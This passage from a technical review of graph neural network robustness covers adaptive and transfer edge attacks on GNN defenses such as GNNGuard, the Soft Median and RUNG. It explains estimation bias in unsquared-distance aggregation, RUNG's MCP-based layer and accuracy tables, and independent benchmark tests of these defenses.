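Most of these attacks were not adaptive. The attacker knew the training data and labels but not the defended model, and computed the changes on a fixed substitute model. Ngo and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of one attack, PR-BCD, and found only marginal differences, but they consider attacks designed to circumvent a particular defense outside the scope of their benchmark.

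This probably explains much of the disagreement. Running PR-BCD on GNNGuard is not an adequate test if the similarity cutoff hides the gradients of the edges most useful to the attacker, so Mujkanovic and colleagues had to change how they computed those gradients. The benchmark's results are relevant to an operator whose attackers don't know about the defense, but they don't show that GNNGuard can withstand attackers who do.

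The results for L¹D-RND are further evidence that the other attacks were poorly matched to GNNGuard. This simple attack chooses edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a substitute model. It was by far the weakest evasion attack against the GCN on all three graphs, but against GNNGuard it was the strongest on PubMed and tied for strongest on Citeseer.

GNNGuard removed every edge from Chameleon, a graph without homophily, so no attack changed any of its predictions. The measure counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not penalize a defense for discarding useful edges. Ngo and colleagues rank RUNG, a later estimator, as the best defense on the two graphs without homophily.

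### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Let $\Phi$ be the set of all graphs that an attacker can create within the budget, and let $\mathrm{acc}(\tilde{\mathbf{A}})$ be the model's accuracy on one of them. The model's robustness is its accuracy on the worst graph in $\Phi$. An attack finds some graph $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ in $\Phi$, which may not be the worst one, so

$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{A}} \in \Phi} \mathrm{acc}(\tilde{\mathbf{A}}) \ \le\ \mathrm{acc}(\hat{\mathbf{A}}).$$

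The set of possible graphs is too large to search completely. With a 5% budget on the smaller Cora graph, the attacker can change 253 of about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, which gives more than $10^{1100}$ possible graphs. Gradient-based attacks examine only a tiny fraction of these and can get stuck at a graph that no small change makes more harmful. PGD also optimizes fractional edges, so the discrete graph it samples at the end may be less harmful.

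Three attacks on Soft Median GDC, each changing 10% of Cora ML's edges, give upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The transferred PR-BCD attack left 75.2% accuracy, the direct greedy attack 74.9% and the direct PR-BCD attack 69.0%. Only the lowest bound is informative, and a better attack could reduce it further. A certificate would provide a lower bound, but the certificates in the previous section cover at most two insertions, and only for the smoothed classifier, while this budget allows 798 changes.

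Comparing a defense with a GCN means comparing upper bounds on their robustness, and Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the GCN's bound is probably closer to its true robustness. Many researchers have developed attacks specifically for the GCN, while each defense has faced only a few tailored attempts. A finding that a defense is no more robust than a GCN is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is more robust. The Soft Median's remaining lead could shrink under stronger attacks.

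Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs so that others can use them as a minimum test. A new defense that does no better than a GCN on one of these graphs is no more robust in the worst case. Passing the test proves much less, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had contained only the graphs designed for other models.

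## Estimation bias and later estimators

In their adaptive tests, Hou and colleagues found that the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN lost accuracy in much the same way as the attack budget grew, although their layers look quite different. They argue that all three share a weakness because they reduce a sum of unsquared distances. Their own network, RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation), replaces the unsquared distance with a penalty that stops growing beyond a certain distance.

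### Squared and unsquared distances

One can read message passing as a way of making the vectors of linked nodes more similar. Let $\mathbf{f}_i$ be the vector of node $i$, and let

$$y_{ij} = \Big\|\frac{\mathbf{f}_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{\mathbf{f}_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|$$

be the difference across the edge between $i$ and $j$. The GCN's aggregation is then one gradient step toward a smaller sum of $y_{ij}^2$ over all edges.

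TWIRLS (Yongyi Yang et al., 2021) adds up the differences themselves instead of their squares. ElasticGNN, introduced in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Jin et al., 2021), combines both sums so that the amount of smoothing can vary across the graph. The unsquared penalty allows this because it penalizes a few large differences much less than a squared penalty does.

Both networks also include an anchor term, $\sum_i \|\mathbf{f}_i - \mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}\|^2$, which keeps each node's final vector close to its initial vector $\mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}$, computed from the node's own features alone. Without this term, the sum would reach its minimum of zero when every node in a connected graph has the same vector up to its degree scaling.

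| Method | Quantity to reduce | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | $\sum y_{ij}^2$ | One weighted sum per layer |
| TWIRLS | $\sum y_{ij}$ plus anchor | Repeated reweighted averages |
| ElasticGNN | $\lambda_1\sum y_{ij} + \lambda_2\sum y_{ij}^2$ plus anchor | A different iterative solver |
| Soft Median | Sum of absolute coordinate differences to the messages, separately for each node | One weighted average |
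| Soft Medoid | Sum of distances to the messages, separately for each node | One weighted average |

TWIRLS is nearly a special case of ElasticGNN with $\lambda_2 = 0$, but it scales the vectors by node degree slightly differently. ElasticGNN can also measure each difference as a sum of absolute coordinate differences, and Hou and colleagues describe the Soft Median as this version with $\lambda_2 = 0$.

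That comparison is looser because the Soft Median has no anchor and holds the neighbors' vectors fixed while it computes the node's new one. It also takes only one step, a softmax-weighted average around the exact median, so even for a single node it only approximately minimizes the sum. The same applies to the Soft Medoid, whose exact counterpart is always one of the messages. At high temperatures both estimators approach the mean, which minimizes squared distances.

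Transfer attacks provide some evidence that the unsquared-distance networks are similar. Hou and colleagues found that the attacks most damaging to these networks usually came from other networks of the same type. TWIRLS was an exception, which they attribute to its single reweighting layer, with which it does not always reach the minimum of its objective.

### A constant pull from every outlier

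A message's pull on the estimate is the slope of its penalty. For a squared distance $y^2$, the slope is $2y$, so a message ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. For an unsquared distance $y$, the slope is always 1. This limits each outlier's influence, but the influence never disappears, and each additional outlier adds the same pull.

With the five clean messages from before (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), each of the first four outliers at 10 raises the median by another 0.05. Hou and colleagues call this accumulating shift estimation bias. They compare it to a known problem in regression, where an unsquared penalty on the coefficients shrinks even the large ones by a constant amount.

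They illustrated the bias with a two-dimensional simulation. The clean points came from a normal distribution around (0, 0) with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the outliers came from one around (8, 8) with variance 0.5. Outliers made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the points. They compared the mean, the geometric median and an estimator based on RUNG's penalty, and plotted each estimate's distance from the mean of the clean points.

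The mean moved far toward the outliers. The geometric median moved much less, but its error grew with the share of outliers, while the third estimator stayed close to the clean mean. The plots come without numbers, but one can calculate the expected shifts for large samples from these distributions:

| Share of outliers | Shift of the mean | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
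| 30% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 45% | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The geometric median's error grows faster than the number of outliers because, as the estimate moves away from the clean cluster, there are fewer clean points nearby to offset the pull of the next outlier.

### Does the bias affect the Soft Median?

The argument does not apply directly to the Soft Median, because its weights fall exponentially with distance and a distant outlier therefore has almost no direct effect. At $T = 1$ in one dimension, a message 10 units from the median has a weight proportional to $e^{-10}$, so its weight multiplied by its distance is about 0.0005, compared with 1 for an unsquared-distance estimator.

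An outlier does affect the Soft Median indirectly, by shifting the median that serves as the reference point. At $T = 0.2$, a typical setting for small graphs, one, two, three and four outliers at 10 shift the Soft Median of the five messages by 0.024, 0.050, 0.068 and 0.091, respectively. The bias accumulates much as it does for the plain median, but is about half the size. At $T = 1$, four outliers shift the estimate by only 0.021. The account therefore fits the Soft Median best at low temperatures.

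The adaptive attack results also suggest that bias is only part of the explanation. Hou and colleagues built RUNG-ℓ1, a version of RUNG with the ordinary unsquared penalty and the same kind of objective as TWIRLS. When local attacks on Citeseer could change 1.5 times as many edges as the target node had, accuracy was 36.0% for RUNG-ℓ1 and 36.7% for TWIRLS, but only 8.7% for the Soft Median. The Soft Median was also much less accurate than the other two on Cora ML. With that many changes, false messages can outnumber genuine ones, and nothing in the Soft Median keeps its estimate close to the node's own features. It also remains vulnerable to nearby outliers because its exponential weights hardly suppress them.

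### RUNG's penalty

RUNG keeps the anchor but replaces $y_{ij}$ with the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which statisticians developed to reduce bias in regression. Its objective is

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \rho_\gamma(y_{ij}) + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{f}_i - \mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}\|^2, \qquad \rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y < \gamma \\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

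MCP is almost the same as the unsquared distance $y$ when $y$ is small, then flattens and becomes constant at the threshold $\gamma$. Its slope is $1 - y/\gamma$ below the threshold and zero above it, so an edge does not pull its two nodes together if they differ by more than $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is infinite, MCP equals the unsquared distance.

To compute the estimate, RUNG turns the penalty into edge weights. The weight is the slope of the penalty with respect to $y^2$:

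$$W_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big).$$

The paper's main text omits the factors of 2, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. The table compares the three penalties for a small and a large difference, with $\gamma = 3$ as in the main experiments.

| Difference | Penalty type | Penalty | Pull | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Squared | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
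| | Unsquared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| | MCP | 0.458 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 4 | Squared | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| | Unsquared | 4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| | MCP | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With $\gamma = 3$, the MCP estimate of the five clean messages stays at exactly 1.0 when one to four outliers with the value 10 are added. Four outliers with the value 2 are within the threshold and move the estimate to 1.2, the same as the median. The threshold therefore has to suit the scale of the messages.

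A threshold that is too small can instead move the estimate to a minority of outliers. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the clean messages are so spread out relative to the threshold that an estimate near one of them gets little reduction in penalty from many of the others. Two identical outliers at 10 then give the total penalty its lowest value at 10, even though there are five clean messages. In Hou and colleagues' simulation, the MCP estimator moved to the outliers only once they were in the majority, but the penalty alone does not guarantee this for every threshold.

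RUNG has some protection against such a cluster because each node's vector starts at $\mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}$, so a false neighbor beyond the threshold has zero weight from the beginning, however many similar ones there are. GNNGuard also compares each neighbor with the receiving node, but RUNG derives its weights from an explicit objective and uses distance instead of cosine similarity.

### Turning the penalty into a layer

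The MCP objective is hard to minimize directly, since it has sharp corners and can have several local minima. Hou and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, which replaces a difficult problem with a series of weighted averages. Each step has two parts:

1. Compute the differences $y_{ij}$ from the current vectors, and from these the weights $W_{ij}$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and reduce the simpler quantity $\sum W_{ij}\,y_{ij}^2$ plus the anchor.

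This works because MCP is a concave function of $y^2$, so its tangent at the current difference never lies below it. The simpler quantity, up to a constant, is therefore an upper bound on the true objective and equals it at the current vectors, so any step that lowers the bound also lowers the objective.

An exact minimization in the second part would require inverting a matrix with a row and column for every node. Ordinary gradient descent avoids this but needs a step size that depends on the graph and the changing weights. If it is too large, the computation diverges, and if it is too small, it takes many layers. RUNG uses a quasi-Newton step, which approximates the matrix of second derivatives by a diagonal one that is trivial to invert. For one node, the result is

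$$\mathbf{f}_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{W_{ij}^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,\mathbf{f}_j^{(k)} + \lambda\,\mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{W_{ij}^{(k)}}{d_i} + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the neighbors. The formula is simple enough to serve as a network layer. RUNG first applies an MLP to each node's features to get $\mathbf{f}_i^{(0)}$, then applies this layer ten times. With the squared penalty, every $W_{ij}$ is 1 and the network becomes the undefended APPNP.

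Hou and colleagues prove that the objective never increases from one layer to the next, without any step-size tuning. Their theorem as printed requires the edge weight to be non-decreasing in $y$, but the proof is valid only if the weight is non-increasing. MCP's weight falls as $y$ grows, so the guarantee holds for RUNG. The theorem does not guarantee that the layers reach the global minimum, or that the prediction at that minimum is correct.

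### Results under adaptive attacks

Hou and colleagues attacked every model in the following tables directly with PGD, after training. The row for the best earlier method gives the highest score any previous method achieved at each budget, so it combines several models. Under attack, the top scorers were mostly the Soft Median, TWIRLS and TWIRLS-T, a variant of TWIRLS that also cuts off edges between nodes with large differences. The first table shows accuracy (%) under local attacks, with budgets given as a share of the target node's degree.

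| Graph | Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| | Best earlier method | 84.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| | RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| | RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Citeseer | MLP | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| | Best earlier method | 80.7 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
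| | RUNG-ℓ1 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| | RUNG | 77.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

RUNG far outperforms earlier methods at high budgets. On Cora ML, it led by 16 points at a 100% budget and by almost 29 points at 200%. RUNG-ℓ1 differs from RUNG only in the penalty, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the threshold. At small budgets on Citeseer, however, the threshold reduced accuracy, and RUNG-ℓ1 did better.

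RUNG compares less well with the MLP. It was 2.7 points ahead on Cora ML at a 20% budget, about equal at 50% and slightly behind at larger budgets. The reported variation between splits for RUNG on the attacked Cora ML graph is 7 to 11 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Under local attack, RUNG mainly avoids the collapse of the other GNNs and gains little or no benefit from the links.

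Its formula may explain why its accuracy levels off near the MLP's. An edge with zero weight still counts toward the degree $d_i$, so it reduces the neighbors' total weight in the layer's denominator. For example, if four genuine neighbors each have $W_{ij} = 0.8$, with $d_i = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.11$, the anchor has about 15% of the total weight in the denominator. If the attacker adds eight edges that RUNG prunes and the other weights stay the same, the anchor's share rises to about 31%. This moves the node's vector closer to the MLP's output, which edge attacks after training cannot change.

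RUNG makes better use of the graph under global attacks, where budgets are a share of all edges:

| Graph | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| | Best earlier method | 86.3 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| | RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| | RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
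| Citeseer | MLP | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| | Best earlier method | 75.3 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| | RUNG-ℓ1 | 75.5 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 53.9 |
| | RUNG | 74.3 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 65.3 |

On Cora ML, RUNG stayed above the MLP until the attack changed 40% of the edges, but at a 10% budget it was only 0.2 points ahead of the Soft Median. Poisoning attacks on Cora ML showed the same pattern, with the two practically tied at 10% and RUNG ahead by 6 points at 40%.

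On the much larger arXiv graph, the gain appeared when a smaller share of edges was changed. When PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, RUNG reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the Soft Median and 41.8% for the GCN. At 1%, RUNG and the Soft Median were equally accurate, and on the clean graph RUNG was slightly less accurate than both other models.

RUNG also outperformed the Soft Median and the GCN when the attacker added new nodes instead of changing existing edges. With 100 injected nodes on Citeseer, its accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 38.9% for the Soft Median and 28.1% for the GCN. Training RUNG on attacked graphs raised its accuracy under a 10% global attack on Cora ML from 75.7% to 79.9%.

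### Ablations and attack strength

Hou and colleagues measured the bias in the trained networks as the squared distance between each node's aggregated vectors on the clean and attacked graphs, summed over all nodes. With the unsquared penalty, the bias grew as the attack budget increased, while with RUNG it stayed near zero. The attackers also adapted to RUNG by choosing edges between nodes with small differences, which are the only edges the threshold keeps and which do less damage.

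The best threshold $\gamma$ depends on the attack. A small $\gamma$ removes more false edges but also more genuine ones, which reduces clean accuracy. RUNG did best with a large threshold at attack budgets of up to 10%, and with a value near 0.5 at budgets of 20% or more. The main experiments use one threshold for all budgets, which is fairer because a defender rarely knows the budget in advance. Three to five layers gave reasonably good results, and more layers improved them.

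The architecture matters about as much as the penalty. When Hou and colleagues put the MCP weights into an ordinary GCN, accuracy under a 10% global attack on Cora ML fell from 75.7% to 71.0%. A GCN multiplies the vectors by a new weight matrix in every layer, so a false neighbor's vector may be distant in one layer and close in the next. RUNG applies all its learned matrices before the first aggregation. In the researchers' tables, the Soft Median beats their GCN version on Cora ML at every attack budget, although they write that this version still outperforms the best unsquared-distance models.

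It is harder to judge whether the attacks on RUNG were strong enough. An edge beyond the threshold has zero weight, so the attacker gets no gradient from it except through its effect on node degrees. GNNGuard's cutoff had created the same problem, which Mujkanovic and colleagues worked around, but the PGD attack that Hou and colleagues describe has no similar workaround. However, Hou and colleagues also tried attacks transferred from every other model, and all did less damage than the direct attack. If missing gradients had seriously weakened the direct attack, one might have expected some transferred attack to do more damage.

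### Limits and independent tests

Hou and colleagues acknowledge three limitations: the improvement is greatest at large budgets, most of their experiments use homophilic graphs, and the method could be more efficient. Ngo and colleagues provide independent evidence on each limitation, but they did not test RUNG against adaptive attacks.

On Cora and Citeseer, their attacks changed RUNG's predictions for an average of 18.8% of targets with one edge and 33.2% with five. The rates for ElasticGNN, averaged over these two graphs and PubMed, were 23.4% and 43.9%. GNNGuard's rates were much lower, at 5.5% and 17.6%, but these attacks were not designed to evade its similarity cutoff, and it performed far worse than RUNG in Hou and colleagues' adaptive tests.

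The benchmark also includes a direct attack on ElasticGNN, which Hou and colleagues had not known how to carry out. Allowed to change five edges per target on Cora, PR-BCD succeeded against 50.1% of targets, almost the same rate as the version computed on another model. This suggests that ElasticGNN has no hidden weakness to this attack, but it doesn't show that ElasticGNN would withstand an attack designed around its solver.

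On Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia pages without homophily, one-edge evasion attacks changed less than 3% of RUNG's predictions, while poisoning changed up to 20.5%. The benchmark's main text presents the low evasion rates as a success, but its appendix cites them as a sign that RUNG fails to generalize. Either reading could be right. Linked nodes on these graphs often differ, so RUNG may prune most of their edges and rely on the nodes' own features. That would make it hard to attack through the edges, but it would also gain little from them.

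In theory, RUNG's running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges, like a GCN's. In the benchmark, training took 131 seconds on Cora, compared with 5 for ElasticGNN and 2 for GNNGuard. On PubMed, it took 71 minutes, compared with 9 and 4 seconds. PubMed has about nine times as many edges as Cora, but RUNG took 33 times as long to train, so the tested implementation probably did not achieve linear growth. Ngo and colleagues could not finish their attacks on RUNG for PubMed within their 120-hour limit.

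### Work after RUNG

Some later papers use RUNG or MedianGCN as baselines, but their tests are not directly comparable with the adaptive ones above. *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) presents HU-GNN, which accounts for uncertainty when passing messages. On Cora, with Metattack changing 5% of the edges, HU-GNN reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for RUNG and 55.3% for the GCN. With 20% of the edges rewired at random, HU-GNN reached 81.9% and RUNG 78.3%. HU-GNN's advantage is notable because RUNG offers little benefit at small budgets. But Metattack is usually computed on an undefended GCN, so the Metattack result is weak evidence of how HU-GNN would perform against edges chosen to defeat it.

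*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) instead aggregates neighbors with expectiles. An expectile is a generalized mean that weights squared errors more heavily on one side than the other, so it can capture more than the center of the neighbors' distribution. The paper's network, ExpectileGCN, remained competitive with MedianGCN and other models as feature and edge corruption increased, especially on Chameleon. The paper's theorems do not directly address robustness. Because an expectile uses squared errors, a single distant outlier can move it arbitrarily far, as with the mean. ExpectileGCN's results under noise are therefore weak evidence about how it would handle deliberate attacks.

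*RGDM* (2026) includes an adaptive evaluation, although it changes the graph before training rather than replacing the aggregation. It generates additional graph structure for a defended network called SG-GSR. The attacker knew about this step and used Metattack to alter 25% of the resulting graph. RGDM still improved SG-GSR's accuracy by 2.3 to 3.9 percentage points on four graphs. When the attacker could also differentiate through the selection of edges, the gains fell to between 1.7 and 3.2 points.
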